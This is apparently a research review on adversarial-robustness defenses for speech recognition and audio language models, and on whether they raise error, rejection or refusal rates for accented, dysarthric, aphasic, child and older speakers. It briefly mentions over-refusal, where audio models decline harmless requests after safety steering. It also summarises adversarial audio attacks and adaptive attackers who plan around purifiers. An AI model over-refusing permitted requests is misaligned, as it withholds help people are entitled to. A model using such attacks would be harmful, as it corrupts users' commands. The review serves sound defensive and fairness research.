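# Robustness defenses in speech AI and what they cost atypical speakers

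## What are the defenses, and whose speech do they handle?

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) software turns speech into text. People use it to dictate letters, control machines and talk to assistants. In each of these uses, an attacker can make the software produce the wrong words by playing a sound near the microphone or mixing one into a recording. Developers have responded with defenses that clean the audio, add noise to it, reject audio that looks suspicious, or refuse more requests. These defenses also act on the speech of people who aren't attackers, and researchers have seldom checked whether they affect all of those people equally.

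*Measuring Equality in Machine Learning Security Defenses* (Richards, Raff and Matuszek, 2023) describes a hypothetical worker in a factory or delivery warehouse who gives voice commands to a robotic machine. Because a wrong movement could injure someone, the manufacturer has added a filter that blocks any command resembling an attack. The manufacturer measured the filter's overall accuracy but never tested it on a varied set of speakers, and in use it repeatedly rejects commands from men in their twenties with Indian accents. When the researchers ran two filters of this kind on recorded commands, false rejections did differ by accent, age and gender.

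### From the microphone to the answer

A conventional voice system is a chain of separate programs. The survey *Voice Agents* (2026) lists an acoustic front end, speech recognition, language understanding, dialogue management, back-end services that carry out the request, and speech synthesis for the reply. The front end usually converts the microphone's waveform to a spectrogram, which shows how much energy the sound has at each frequency over time. *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (Tabrej, Deb and colleagues, 2025) describes a recognizer in which an encoder network turns the spectrogram into internal features and a decoder turns those features into text, sometimes with help from a language model that favors likely word sequences.

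The stages after speech recognition use only the transcript, so a recognition error affects them too. In a noisy-audio example from *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (2026), the recognizer transcribed "Heat down" as "Feet down", and the text model then chose the wrong object and the wrong action.

Newer assistants can use a large audio language model, which responds to speech and other sound without first transcribing it. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which an acoustic encoder feeds a projector, which converts audio features into a form that a language model accepts. These models can still behave much like the older chain of a speech recognizer and a text model. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) found one of them, Ultravox, almost indistinguishable from a matched chain, and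 found that the chains did better in background noise.

The classic attack on a recognizer is the adversarial example, audio that someone has altered slightly, usually so that people barely notice, to force a wrong output. Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026), in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, altered audiobook recordings by at most a thousandth of their peak level. With random noise of that size, the error rate of Whisper, OpenAI's open recognizer, stayed at about 5%. An alteration of the same size computed from the model's internals raised it to 38%.

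Defenses against such attacks exist at every stage of speech processing. Purification reprocesses the audio between the microphone and the recognizer, for instance by compressing and rebuilding it, to try to remove the attacker's alteration. In tests by Prescott and colleagues, neural codecs (compression programs built on neural networks) reduced Whisper's 38% to 9–11% when the attacker had not planned for the codec. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) points out that purification processes every input, genuine or not. Every speaker's audio therefore goes through it.

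Noise injection acts at the same point. The system adds random noise to drown out the alteration. In a version called randomized smoothing, it often does this many times and combines the model's answers.

Adversarial training changes the recognizer itself. Developers attack the model during training and teach it to give the right output anyway. This mostly helps against attacks like the ones they used.

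A rejection filter either blocks audio or passes it through unchanged. Some filters classify the sound directly, while others check for inconsistent outputs. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) lists one method that compares the transcript of a segment with that of the whole recording, and another that compares the output of several models. The false rejection rate is the share of genuine, harmless audio that a filter blocks.

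Safety refusals come last, in the language model that composes the answer. Developers train or steer the model to decline harmful requests, which are often the danger at this stage and are perhaps disguised by tone or accent. When a model declines a harmless request, researchers call it over-refusal. *SARSteer* (2025), which pushes a model's internal activity toward refusal when a request is harmful, found that one defense prompt that gave more protection also made the model somewhat less helpful. Luo and colleagues consider defenses for audio language models less mature than the attacks, and most of these defenses deal only with harmful requests.

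### How to count the errors

The usual measure of a recognizer's mistakes is the word error rate (WER). Line up the transcript with what the person said, count the substituted words $S$, the deleted words $D$ and the inserted words $I$, and divide by the number of words spoken, $N$:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Suppose the warehouse worker says "please move the blue crate to the loading bay now", and the transcript reads "please move the new crate to loading bay right now". The transcript replaces "blue" with "new", drops the second "the", and adds "right". Three errors in ten spoken words give a WER of 30%.

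WER can exceed 100% because it counts inserted words as errors. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a speaker with an Indian accent said ten words, "boyd was not always popular with rank and file officers", and Whisper produced "the 1st day of" over and over. Three copies of that phrase would be twelve wrong words, counted as ten substitutions and two insertions, for a WER of 120%.

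Character error rate (CER) applies the same calculation to characters, and researchers often prefer it for languages that don't put spaces between words. If a system transcribes "Heat down" as "Feet down", it gets one of the two words wrong but only two of the eight letters. The WER is therefore 50% and the CER 25%, though neither figure measures how the mistake affects the heating.

Signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) describes the recording. It compares the power of the speech with the power of the noise, in decibels:

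$$\text{SNR} = 10 \log_{10}\left(\frac{P_{\text{speech}}}{P_{\text{noise}}}\right)$$

At a signal-to-noise ratio of 0 dB, speech and noise are equally strong. At 10 dB the speech has ten times the power of the noise, and at 30 dB a thousand times. *When De-noising Hurts* (Chondhekar, Murukuri and colleagues, 2025), a study of transcribing medical consultations, equates 10 dB with a busy clinical area, 30 dB with moderate noise and 50 dB with a mild background. Attacks on speaker verification, the software that checks who is talking, often stay above 30 dB, according to *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification*, which means the alteration has less than a thousandth of the power of the voice.

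Ginjala and colleagues compare groups using the max/min ratio, which is the highest group error rate divided by the lowest, so 1 means equal rates. One recognizer they tested, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, had word error rates between 4.41% and 8.03% across six accent groups, a ratio of 1.82.

The ratio of two groups' WERs is misleading when reported alone. If a defense adds ten percentage points to WERs of 5% and 10%, the ratio falls from 2 to 1.33 even though both groups are worse off. Ginjala and colleagues found the same problem with no defense involved. The recognizer with the smallest relative gap between ethnic groups had a WER of 42% for Black speakers. They recommend reporting each group's WER alongside the ratio.

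### The speakers

Atypical speakers are people whose speech or setting is rare in the data used to build a system. The term describes the data more than the person. A Nigerian accent is common in Lagos, for example, but its speakers are atypical for a system built with few recordings of it.

Speakers with an accent form some vowels and consonants differently from the speakers who dominate the training data, and their prosody (stress, rhythm and intonation) often differs too. Ginjala and colleagues suggest that recognizing accented speech depends on small phonetic and prosodic cues that compression easily loses, so defenses that use compression may make accented speech harder to recognize.

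Dysarthria is a motor speech disorder, caused for example by cerebral palsy, ALS or Parkinson's disease, that makes speech less clear. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (Alsayegh and Masood, 2025) lists imprecise consonants, distorted vowels, unusual prosody, too much resonance through the nose, and a varying speaking rate. Its data covers only eight speakers, yet the leading commercial systems had a word error rate of around 1 to 2% on mild dysarthria, while every system exceeded 51% on severe cases, so an average over dysarthric speakers describes hardly any of them. Stuttering disrupts the timing of speech through repeated sounds, stretched sounds and silent blocks, though the individual sounds may be quite ordinary.

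Children have shorter vocal tracts than adults, which raises their pitch and their formants, the resonances that distinguish vowels. Their speech also varies more, both from child to child and from one utterance to the next, as *Deep Learning Techniques for Phoneme Recognition in Italian Children's Speech* (2026) explains, and common audio features are based on models of adult hearing that may suit it poorly. Some children also have dysarthria, which affects up to 78% of those with cerebral palsy, according to *Voice-Controlled Scratch for Children with (Motor) Disabilities* (2026).

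People in noisy places may have typical voices, but in their recordings, machinery, traffic or other people's talk covers part of the speech, and echoes from hard walls blur it. Unlike an accent, these problems depend on the speaker's surroundings and can change if, for example, the speaker closes a door.

### Cost without an attack, protection during one

A defense can fail a group of speakers in two ways. It can cause extra word errors, rejections or refusals when nobody is attacking, or it can protect the group poorly when somebody is. Richards and colleagues measure the two separately. For protection, they track each group's accuracy as attacks grow stronger. For filters, they count false rejections on clean recordings. That count involves no attack, so its validity doesn't depend on whether a simulated attack was strong enough.

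A defense can protect a group completely and still serve it terribly. A filter that rejected everything the group said would stop every attack, but the group couldn't use the recognizer. A defense can also make an attack's effect worse. On wav2vec 2.0, another widely used recognizer, the attack by Prescott and colleagues raised the WER from 4% to 10%, and passing the attacked audio through heavy MP3 compression raised it to 17.5%.

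For most people, the errors a defense adds to benign input probably matter more than the errors it prevents under attack, because most of what they say to a machine is not an attack. Suppose a defense adds 3 points of WER to ordinary speech and removes 28 points under attack, about as much as the neural codecs did for Whisper. It would reduce total word errors only if more than roughly one input in ten were an attack. The case for such a defense therefore depends on attacker-chosen errors doing far more harm than accidental ones, which is plausible for a warehouse robot but much less so for dictation.

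### Two hypotheses

The main hypothesis is that defenses harm atypical speakers more than others. A defense relies on some model of normal speech, even if only implicitly. A codec rebuilds audio from patterns in its training data. A filter that compares several recognizers assumes that they agree when the audio has not been attacked, but they may disagree on severely dysarthric speech. Speech far from the model is therefore likely to be altered more or rejected more often. Diffusion purifiers, which rebuild the audio with a generative model, typically don't adjust for this difference. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) observes that existing ones apply the same schedule to every input. Noise injection fits the hypothesis less well because it adds the same kind of noise to everyone's speech. It probably does the most harm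 to speakers whose words the recognizer already struggled to identify.

Some evidence from related processes supports this. In *How Robust Are Neural Audio Codecs for African Speech?*, Okocha and Grant (2026) passed conversations in African-accented English through neural codecs, which are compression programs trained mostly on Western English. Whisper's WER was 17.3% on the original recordings and at least 28% for every codec setting in their main table. In a separate test, WER with one of the codecs fell from 21.2% to 17.8% after the researchers adapted the codec to about 35 hours of African-accented speech without changing the recognizer. The mismatch between codec and speaker therefore seems to account for part of the lost accuracy. But the researchers didn't test any defenses, and they had no comparison group of typical speakers, for whom accuracy might have dropped just as much.

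*Generalizability of Predictive and Generative Speech Enhancement Models to Pathological Speakers* (Hou, Jukić and Kodrasi, 2025) tests two speech enhancement models on people with Parkinson's disease and, for comparison, on healthy controls. Speech enhancement removes noise to make speech clearer. It is technically similar to purification but is not a security measure. Both models were trained on Spanish speakers without speech disorders, and both improved the signal-to-distortion ratio less for the patients than for the controls, one by 2.8 dB versus 4.2 dB and the other by 0.4 dB versus 1.4 dB. These measures don't show whether a speech recognizer would have made fewer mistakes.

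The rival hypothesis is that a defense may help speakers whose audio is poor. A purifier that removes an attacker's alteration might also remove traffic noise, and a recognizer hardened with artificial noise might handle real street noise better. Results from Chondhekar and colleagues count against the idea that purifiers help. They ran a standard denoiser on 500 mock consultations, with and without added noise, before passing them to four recognizers. Error rates rose in all 40 combinations of recognizer and condition, by 1.1 to 46.6 percentage points. Their explanation is that modern recognizers have already learned to handle noise and that the denoiser removes detail they need. They tested only one denoiser, which again is not a defense, and did not test the effect of hardening the recognizer itself.

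Both hypotheses could be right about different people. A good enough cleaner could remove traffic noise, which is separate from the voice, but removing an accent or a child's pitch damages the voice itself. The rival hypothesis is therefore most likely to hold for typical speakers in noisy places, and least likely for a child or a dysarthric speaker in a quiet room. A fair test compares how much the defense changes each group's error rate, because the groups start from very different levels.

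## How unequal is speech recognition before a defense is added?

Speech recognizers have different error rates for different groups even before a defense is added. In 2020, Koenecke and colleagues found that five commercial recognizers made roughly twice as many errors on Black speakers as on White speakers (as recounted by Ginjala and colleagues). Audits from 2025 and 2026 cover newer recognizers and more kinds of speakers, and they still find large gaps. Which group has the highest error rate, and by how much, depends a good deal on the recognizer.

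### Ethnicity and accent in English

Ginjala and colleagues tested nine openly available models on about 43,000 recordings from two collections, first without added noise. In Meta's Fair-Speech, speakers of American English all read the same sentences, so differences in vocabulary can't explain differences in errors. In Common Voice, volunteers read sentences aloud and report their own accent. On LibriSpeech, a standard test of audiobook recordings, all nine models had a WER of 3.5% or less. The table gives the WER, in percent, of six of them on the more varied speakers.

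| Model | White (Fair-Speech) | Black (Fair-Speech) | Canadian accent (Common Voice) | Indian accent (Common Voice) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 26.3 | 41.6 | 11.8 | 25.2 |
| Whisper-small | 10.5 | 18.6 | 6.3 | 17.6 |
| Whisper-large-v3 | 9.4 | 10.2 | 3.6 | 19.0 |
| Canary-Qwen-2.5B | 4.9 | 11.7 | 4.8 | 7.2 |
| Granite-Speech-8B | 7.6 | 12.1 | 4.3 | 12.9 |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 2.8 | 8.5 | 4.6 | 7.8 |

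Black speakers had the highest WER of the seven ethnic groups with all nine models. Whisper-large-v3 was the only model whose gap between Black and White speakers was small enough to be due to chance, but it was still unequal across other groups, with a WER of just 3.3% for Asian speakers.

Whisper-large-v3 was also the least equal model on accents. Its WER was 19.0% for Indian accents and 3.6% for Canadian ones, a max/min ratio of 5.34, compared with 1.82 for Qwen3-ASR-1.7B. Switching from Whisper-large-v3 to Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, which is also free, would lower the WER for someone with an Indian accent by about 11 percentage points, more than many defenses would add. A model that is fairer across one set of groups may be less fair across another. From Whisper-small to Whisper-large-v3, the ratio fell from 4.04 to 3.13 across ethnic groups but rose from 3.23 to 5.34 across accents.

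Speech recognition can also be less accurate for native speakers than for non-native speakers. On Fair-Speech, Whisper-large-v3 had a WER of 8.2% for participants whose first language was English and 3.8% for those whose first language was Mandarin. The researchers attribute this gap to ethnicity, because Black and Native American speakers made up a disproportionate share of the English group.

### Children, older adults and second-language speakers

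In *Back to Basics*, Tay, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested seven recognizers, including Whisper, GPT-4o Transcribe and Gemini 3 Pro, on WildASR, a benchmark they built from recordings of real people. The recognizers' word error rates ranged from 18.2% to 29.4% on English-speaking children, compared with 2.2% to 6.8% on adults with non-native English accents and at most 2.9% on older adults. Human annotators had little trouble with samples from the benchmark, averaging an error rate of 4.7%.

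The Chinese results look quite different, with character error rates of 23–65% for children aged three to five, 19–53% for older adults and 7.5–62.5% for speakers with regional accents. The two sets of older adults are hard to compare because the English set begins at age 50, while the Chinese recordings come from conversations among very old people. Some of the contrast probably reflects age and speaking style more than language.

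Whether speech recognition is worse for older adults speaking English seems to depend on the model. In the Fair-Speech tests, people aged 46 to 65, the oldest group in the dataset, had the highest WER of any age group with the two larger Whisper models and the lowest with both Qwen3 models.

The ranking by age is clearer in Dutch. In *Speech recognition performance disparities between Dutch diverse speaker groups*, Zhang, De Valck and Scharenborg (2026) tested nine systems from large companies and three models they trained themselves. Among native speakers in the Netherlands, all twelve did best on teenagers. On read speech, they did worst on children, with older adults in between. The largest gap between age groups was 16.1 percentage points.

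All twelve systems did significantly worse on second-language speakers of Dutch in the Netherlands than on native speakers, by up to 41.4 points. Most of the adult second-language speakers were beginners and none was above lower-intermediate level, so hesitation and unusual sentences may account for part of the gap, along with accent. Their low proficiency could also explain why non-native speakers fare so much better in the English results of Tay and colleagues. Regional accents mattered much less in Dutch, except among older people from the south of the Netherlands.

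### Dysarthria and aphasia

The Dutch audit included one man with severe dysarthria. Of the twelve recognizers tested, Whisper-large-v3 did best on his speech, with a WER above 75%. Google's Chirp 2 did worst, although it had the lowest overall WER on every test of people without dysarthria, so a buyer who chose by average accuracy would have chosen the worst recognizer for him. Alsayegh and Masood's English results for severe dysarthria are not much better, with WERs all above 51%.

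In *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026) ran six commercial services on interviews with 321 people with aphasia and 216 people without it. Aphasia is a language disorder that follows brain damage and makes it hard to find or produce words. Each service had a WER 6 to 10 points higher for the people with aphasia. The gap persisted when the researchers matched the two groups on age, gender, ethnicity, education, background noise and length of speech.

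WER varied widely around the average. It was 7% for the comparison group and 13% for people with fluent aphasia, who produce full sentences with some wrong words. It rose to 21% for people with non-fluent aphasia, who speak in short, effortful phrases, and to 30.5% for people with global aphasia, the most severe type, though only 12 participants had it. The ranking of services also changed with severity, with Whisper third on the mildest type and last on global aphasia.

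The researchers removed fillers, word fragments and repetitions before scoring, so these figures don't come from counting every "um" as an error. The people with aphasia they consulted wanted their speech transcribed this way. The transcripts date from October 2023, and at least one of the services has since replaced its model.

### Do newer systems close the gap?

In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues tested 16 recognizers released between 2021 and 2025 on eight English datasets. In each dataset, they compared a standard accent with the accent that had the highest average WER. The average gap ranged from 9 points, between Irish and southern British English, to 26 points, between Vietnamese-accented and mainstream American English. The gap shrank significantly over time in only two datasets, so a developer who adds a defense now can't count on the next model to make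 up for the harm.

Progress was also less reliable for the minority accents. When a later system did worse than an earlier one, the error rate rose more on average for the minority accent in all eight datasets, and significantly more in six. The largest rise was 65 points, for speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language, between a version of Whisper and Meta's MMS.

That comparison is imperfect because another company built MMS, mainly to cover more than a thousand languages, so it isn't a successor to Whisper. Choosing the worst accent in each dataset also guarantees a sizable gap. The comparison still supports the weaker claim that a new release can make recognition much worse for some accents while barely changing it for standard American English.

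In the Dutch audit, Microsoft's recognizer got worse between June 2024 and July 2025 in 19 of 20 combinations of speaker group and speech type. The gaps by age, gender and region hardly changed, and the gap between native and second-language speakers narrowed in three of the four speech types. So updates can lower accuracy without widening the gaps between groups, and an audit of one version is weak evidence about the next.

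### Why the gaps exist

Scarce training data is the most obvious cause. In the WildASR test, Qwen2-Audio had a character error rate of 7.5% on Chinese regional accents, while the other six systems had rates between 38% and 62.5%. Tay and colleagues think its developer, Alibaba, trained it on a broader range of Chinese speech. Developers who don't test on an accent are also unlikely to notice that they need more training data for it. Metzger and colleagues found that only 12 of the 61 benchmark evaluations in the technical reports for the 16 systems they studied took accent diversity into account.

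Acoustic distance from typical speech also matters, and its effect can be partly separated from that of unfamiliarity. *Comparing Human and Automatic Recognition of Dutch Dysarthric Continuous Speech* (Zhang, de Groot and colleagues, 2026) tested human listeners and three standard recognizers on recordings of a man with severe dysarthria. Both groups averaged a WER above 70%, so his speech is hard in itself, in a way that the children's speech in WildASR is not. But further training recognizers on his own recordings reduced the WER to a little above 23%, lower than that of the human listeners. Even here, much of the difficulty came from unfamiliarity, since a system could recover the words from the sound once it had learned how this man produces them.

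Pitch seems to explain less of children's higher error rate than one might expect. Tay and colleagues had a speech synthesizer read transcripts of real children's speech in a childlike voice. Whisper's WER was 3.7% on the synthetic speech and 21.7% on the real speech. The synthetic voices had roughly the right pitch but lacked the children's hesitations and unsteady articulation, which probably caused most of the errors. A developer who tests a defense on synthetic children's speech could easily miss any harm it does to real children.

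The third cause is the decoder. Most modern decoders rely on a language model, whose predictions can override the audio when the sound is unfamiliar. Whisper-large-v3 inserted almost ten extra words per hundred spoken by people with Indian accents, but fewer than one per hundred for American accents. These insertions made up half its errors on Indian accents. About 43% of the insertions were repetition loops, 48% were grammatical filler, and the remaining 9% or so changed the meaning. In one case the speaker said "grow sea monkeys" and the transcript read "go and see what happens".

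This larger model replaced 8.3% of Indian speakers' words with wrong ones, compared with 12.9% for Whisper-small, but its insertions of invented text cancelled out the whole gain. Other systems have similar failures on dysarthric speech. Zhang and colleagues traced Chirp 2's poor result to an exceptionally high insertion rate, and Alsayegh and Masood found that GPT-4o sometimes switched to other languages. Instructing GPT-4o to transcribe word for word cut its WER on severe dysarthria from 60.1% to 52.9%, mostly by preventing these switches.

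Invented text can't explain the whole gap, because wav2vec 2.0 has no language model and still had twice the WER on Indian accents that it had on Canadian ones. The encoder may also contribute. Among three newer models of about two billion parameters, the accent ratio was 1.82 for the model that compresses audio least, 2.00 for the next, and 3.30 for the one that compresses it most. The models also had different training data, so Ginjala and colleagues can't be sure that compression is responsible.

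### Who is missing from the audits

The best evidence concerns adults reading English aloud, but even those samples quickly become small once researchers divide them into groups. The finding about Whisper and Indian accents rests on 511 recordings. WildASR has 300 to 1,000 recordings for each demographic group and language, and covers children in only two languages. For severe dysarthria, the tests by Alsayegh and Masood included only four English speakers, and each of the Dutch studies included only one speaker.

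None of these audits reports results for people who stutter. The closest evidence is from the aphasia study, where each additional percentage point of silence in a recording was associated with about 0.2 points more WER. Silent blocks in stuttering might have a similar effect, but that is a guess. People in noisy places are also poorly covered, because researchers usually add noise to existing recordings instead of recording people who live or work in noise. The added noise widens the accent gap in some models. Very few studies have measured combinations, such as a child with dysarthria or a second-language speaker on a factory floor.

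Test settings can matter as much as the speaker. When Zhang and colleagues joined short Dutch recordings into long ones, Whisper-large-v2's word error rate fell by 12 percentage points on average, even though the speakers and words were the same. Comparing one group's error rate from one study with another group's from a different study therefore can't reliably show a gap between the groups. Similarly, we can measure how much a defense raises error rates only if the recordings and settings are the same with and without it.

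### Room for added errors

The same increase in WER forces more repeated attempts on speakers whose WER is already high. Suppose a defense adds five percentage points to everyone's WER and, for simplicity, that each word is wrong independently of the others. A speaker who starts at 5% gets a five-word command through without a mistake 77% of the time before the defense and 59% after it, so the average number of tries rises from 1.3 to 1.7. For a speaker who starts at 20%, which is about where the better systems are for English-speaking children, the average rises from 3.1 to 4.2. The defense therefore adds nearly three times as many tries for the second speaker as for the first. The real difference is probably bigger, because a recognizer that mishears someone's accent once is likely to mishear it again.

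At the highest error rates, a defense can do little further harm. Zhang and colleagues consider a WER above 75% far from usable. When a defense barely changes such a figure, the speaker is no better off, because the recognizer was already useless to him. The people most at risk from a defense are those for whom recognition only just works, such as many children, second-language speakers and people with milder speech disorders, because a few more errors could make them give up on it.

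## Does cleaning the audio hurt some speakers more?

Cleaning the audio probably hurts some speakers more than others, most clearly people with dysarthria, but the evidence for this comes from speech enhancement. Researchers who test purification as a defense usually report one average for all speakers, mostly from recordings of people reading audiobooks or saying single digits. The average harm on these recordings is small.

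### Filters and ordinary compression

The simplest purifiers are filters. A low-pass filter removes all sound above a chosen frequency. A digital recording consists of thousands of measurements per second, called samples, and median smoothing replaces each sample with the median of its neighbors. Adversarial alterations depend on fine detail, so a slight change to the audio can break them while leaving the words clear. Compressing audio as MP3, common for music files, or Opus, common for internet calls, has a similar effect because both formats discard detail that listeners are unlikely to miss, and attackers hide alterations in that same detail.

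*Defending Against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested five simple filters on software that recognizes spoken digits. Accuracy stayed at 99 or 100% on clean recordings, but fell to 1% against an attacker who knew about the filter and planned for it. A defense that barely affects accuracy on clean recordings may just change the audio too little to stop an attack.

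In tests by Prescott and colleagues, heavy compression with Opus, at 4.5 kilobits per second, halved Whisper's word error rate on attacked audio, from 38% to 19%, when the attacker hadn't planned for it. But like MP3, it made wav2vec 2.0's transcripts of attacked audio worse, adding more errors than the attack had.

### Neural codecs

A neural codec has an encoder, which turns the waveform into a series of vectors, and a decoder, which rebuilds the sound from them. Between the two, residual vector quantization rounds off each vector using codebooks, fixed lists of vectors that the codec learned in training. If $r_1$ is the encoder's output, stage $k$ replaces $r_k$ with the nearest codebook entry $q_k$ and passes on the remainder:

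$$r_{k+1} = r_k - q_k$$

The decoder receives the sum $q_1 + q_2 + \dots + q_N$, where $N$ is the number of codebooks.

Suppose the encoder outputs a single number, 7.3, instead of a vector. The first codebook contains multiples of 5, and the second contains whole numbers. The first stage picks the nearest entry, 5, which leaves 2.3. The second stage picks 2, so the decoder receives 7. If an attacker shifts 7.3 to 7.4, the decoder still receives 7, so the attack has no effect. But a real difference of that size between two speech sounds is lost too. With only the first codebook, 5.0 and 7.4 both become 5.

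Codebooks probably have fewer entries near sounds that were rare in the training data. If so, rounding to the nearest entry would move an unusual vowel further than a common one, and a codec would distort atypical speech more.

Prescott and colleagues varied the number of codebooks from 2 to 32. When the attacker ignored the codec, Whisper usually made the fewest errors at intermediate settings, because few codebooks garble the speech and many preserve the attack. They then simulated an attacker who accounted for the codec by using a smooth approximation of its rounding. Intermediate settings then lost most of their advantage, and adding codebooks often lowered the WER or left it about the same. A developer who uses few codebooks to protect against attacks may therefore be degrading everyone's speech without gaining protection.

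For audiobook readers, a good codec does little harm. When attacked recordings were passed through a codec called Mimi, wav2vec 2.0 had a word error rate of 5.2%, compared with 3.9% on clean recordings without a codec. The 1.3-point difference includes both the codec's own damage and whatever remained of the attack.

The harm looks much greater for the African-accented conversations that Okocha and Grant tested, but its size is uncertain. Whisper's WER was 17.3% on uncompressed audio. With the DAC codec at 8 kbps, it was 29.7% in their main comparison and 21.2% in their test of adapting the codec, each time on 49 recordings, so the codec could have added anywhere from 4 to 12 points. With NVIDIA's Parakeet recognizer, the same codec added only about 1 point, so the harm depends heavily on the recognizer. Coarser settings were much worse. At 0.31 kbps, the SemantiCodec codec raised Whisper's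 WER to 76%.

Altwlkany, Kuric and Lacic (2025) compared groups of speakers directly in *On the Language and Gender Biases in PSTN, VoIP and Neural Audio Codecs*. They passed recordings of 630 American speakers through telephone, internet and neural codecs, then used ViSQOL, an automatic measure of perceived quality, to score how close each result was to the original. Women's voices lost more quality than men's with every codec. The difference between the averages was 1.24 times the typical spread within each group for one telephone codec, but 0.18 times for the neural codec EnCodec at 6 kbps. They found no bias by age, race, education or American dialect region.

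That result counts somewhat against the idea that codecs damage unfamiliar voices more. But American dialects are fairly familiar to a codec trained largely on English, and the recordings include no foreign accents or speech disorders. In a second test, on 17 languages, the neural codec's scores did vary by language, with EnCodec at 12 kbps scoring 3.14 out of 5 on Dutch and 3.46 on Spanish. These scores don't show whether such differences lead to recognition errors. In Okocha and Grant's tests, codec settings with better ViSQOL scores tended to have lower word error rates, but that compares settings, not speakers.

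### Diffusion

A diffusion purifier drowns the alteration in random noise and then removes the noise. AudioPure, the system that Wu and colleagues built, first mixes the recording $x$ with Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon$$

Here $t$ is the number of steps, and $\bar\alpha_t$ is the share of the recording's power that remains after them. Each step $s$ has a small preset noise level $\beta_s$, and $\bar\alpha_t$ is the product of the factors $\alpha_s = 1-\beta_s$ up to step $t$, so it starts near 1 and falls toward 0 as $t$ grows.

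The system then works backward one step at a time. A neural network $\varepsilon_\theta$ estimates the noise in $x_t$, and the purifier subtracts part of that estimate:

$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(x_t - \frac{\beta_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\right) + \sigma_t z$$

The last term adds a little fresh noise $z$, scaled by $\sigma_t$. After $t$ such steps, the result goes to the recognizer. The network learned what speech sounds like from its training recordings, so it could remove part of a very different voice as noise.

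A noise schedule in Wu and colleagues' paper has levels of 0.0001, 0.0002 and 0.0003 for its first three steps. After those steps $\bar\alpha_3$ is about 0.9994, so the recording keeps nearly all its amplitude, and the added noise has a standard deviation of about 0.024. Their standard attack changes no sample by more than 0.002, about a twelfth of that. The noise is also larger than many weak consonants in a quiet recording.

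More steps remove more of the attack for a reason that Wu and colleagues prove. Let $p_t$ be the distribution of clean recordings after $t$ steps of noise, with $t$ now continuous, and let $q_t$ be the distribution of attacked ones. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$, a measure of how different two distributions are, changes at the rate

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial t} D_{KL}(p_t \,\|\, q_t) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\beta(t)\, D_F(p_t \,\|\, q_t) \le 0$$

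where $D_F$, the Fisher divergence, is never negative. So attacked and clean recordings keep getting harder to tell apart as noise accumulates.

The proof also applies to distributions that involve no attack, such as recordings of "five" and recordings of "nine", which grow more alike with every step. Small differences are likely to vanish first, so the distinction between two words would disappear sooner for a speaker with imprecise consonants than for one who pronounces them clearly. The network would then have to fill in the missing sound from what it learned in training.

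Both effects of adding steps appear in the digit recognizer's accuracy under attack. The table shows this accuracy in percent for two attacks, one that changes each sample by at most 0.002 and one that changes it by up to eight times as much.

| Largest change to a sample | No purifier | 1 step | 3 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 3 | 94 | 89 | 84 | 67 |
| 0.016 | 0 | 0 | 53 | 69 | 63 |

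One step is enough to counter the small attack, and each further step in the table lowers accuracy because it removes more of the word. The large attack takes about five steps to counter, so a developer who prepares for strong attacks has to accept more damage to ordinary speech.

### The average cost of purification

On clean digits, three steps of AudioPure lowered accuracy from 100% to 97%. On a second set, with only four keywords, two steps lowered it from 100% to 91%. Both vocabularies are small, so a damaged word has few others to be confused with.

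More recent figures come from *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026). Its main measure is the equal error rate, a speaker-verification system's error rate when its threshold is set to reject genuine speakers as often as it accepts impostors. The researchers also had Whisper transcribe 1,000 clean audiobook recordings after purification. Figures in the table are percentages.

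| Purifier | Equal error rate, no attack | Equal error rate, attacked | WER, clean audiobooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25 | 69.35 | 3.88 |
| AudioPure, 1 step | 2.90 | 3.85 | 3.20 |
| SpeechTokenizer (neural codec) | 2.50 | 9.85 | 3.10 |
| PnP-Diff (learned noise) | 1.75 | 4.45 | 3.14 |

AudioPure more than doubled the verification error even without an attack, and with three steps the rate reached 6.40%, but the audiobook transcripts got no worse. These purifiers seem to degrade the differences between voices before they degrade the words, at least for people reading clearly.

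Audiobooks may be too easy a test, though. The researchers also tested attacked clips from VoxCeleb, a collection of YouTube videos. Whisper's transcripts of these clips differed from its transcripts of the originals by 4.7% without a purifier and by 8.6% with AudioPure. The attack targeted speaker verification, not transcription, so the purifier itself probably caused most of the increase.

The same study also tested AudioPure's noising stage alone, without the network that removes the noise. Protection was nearly the same, and the error rate without an attack was slightly lower, at 2.80% after one step and 5.70% after three. This matters for atypical speakers because the network is the part that depends on a model of normal speech. It seems a developer could leave the network out for speaker verification and lose little. Nobody has shown this for speech recognition.

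None of these purification experiments includes results by accent, age or speech disorder. Prescott and colleagues drew their recordings about evenly from the speakers in their audiobook collection to make the sample more diverse, but they report only averages. Purification could hurt a small group of speakers badly even if the average harm is near zero.

### Dysarthric speech

The closest evidence comparing groups of speakers comes from research on speech enhancement, which removes audible noise. Like purifiers, enhancers pass altered audio to a recognizer that may never have been trained on it, and some are diffusion models, as AudioPure is. But enhancers usually change the recording more than one or two steps of AudioPure would. Enhancement results may therefore indicate the direction of any harm from purification, but not its size.

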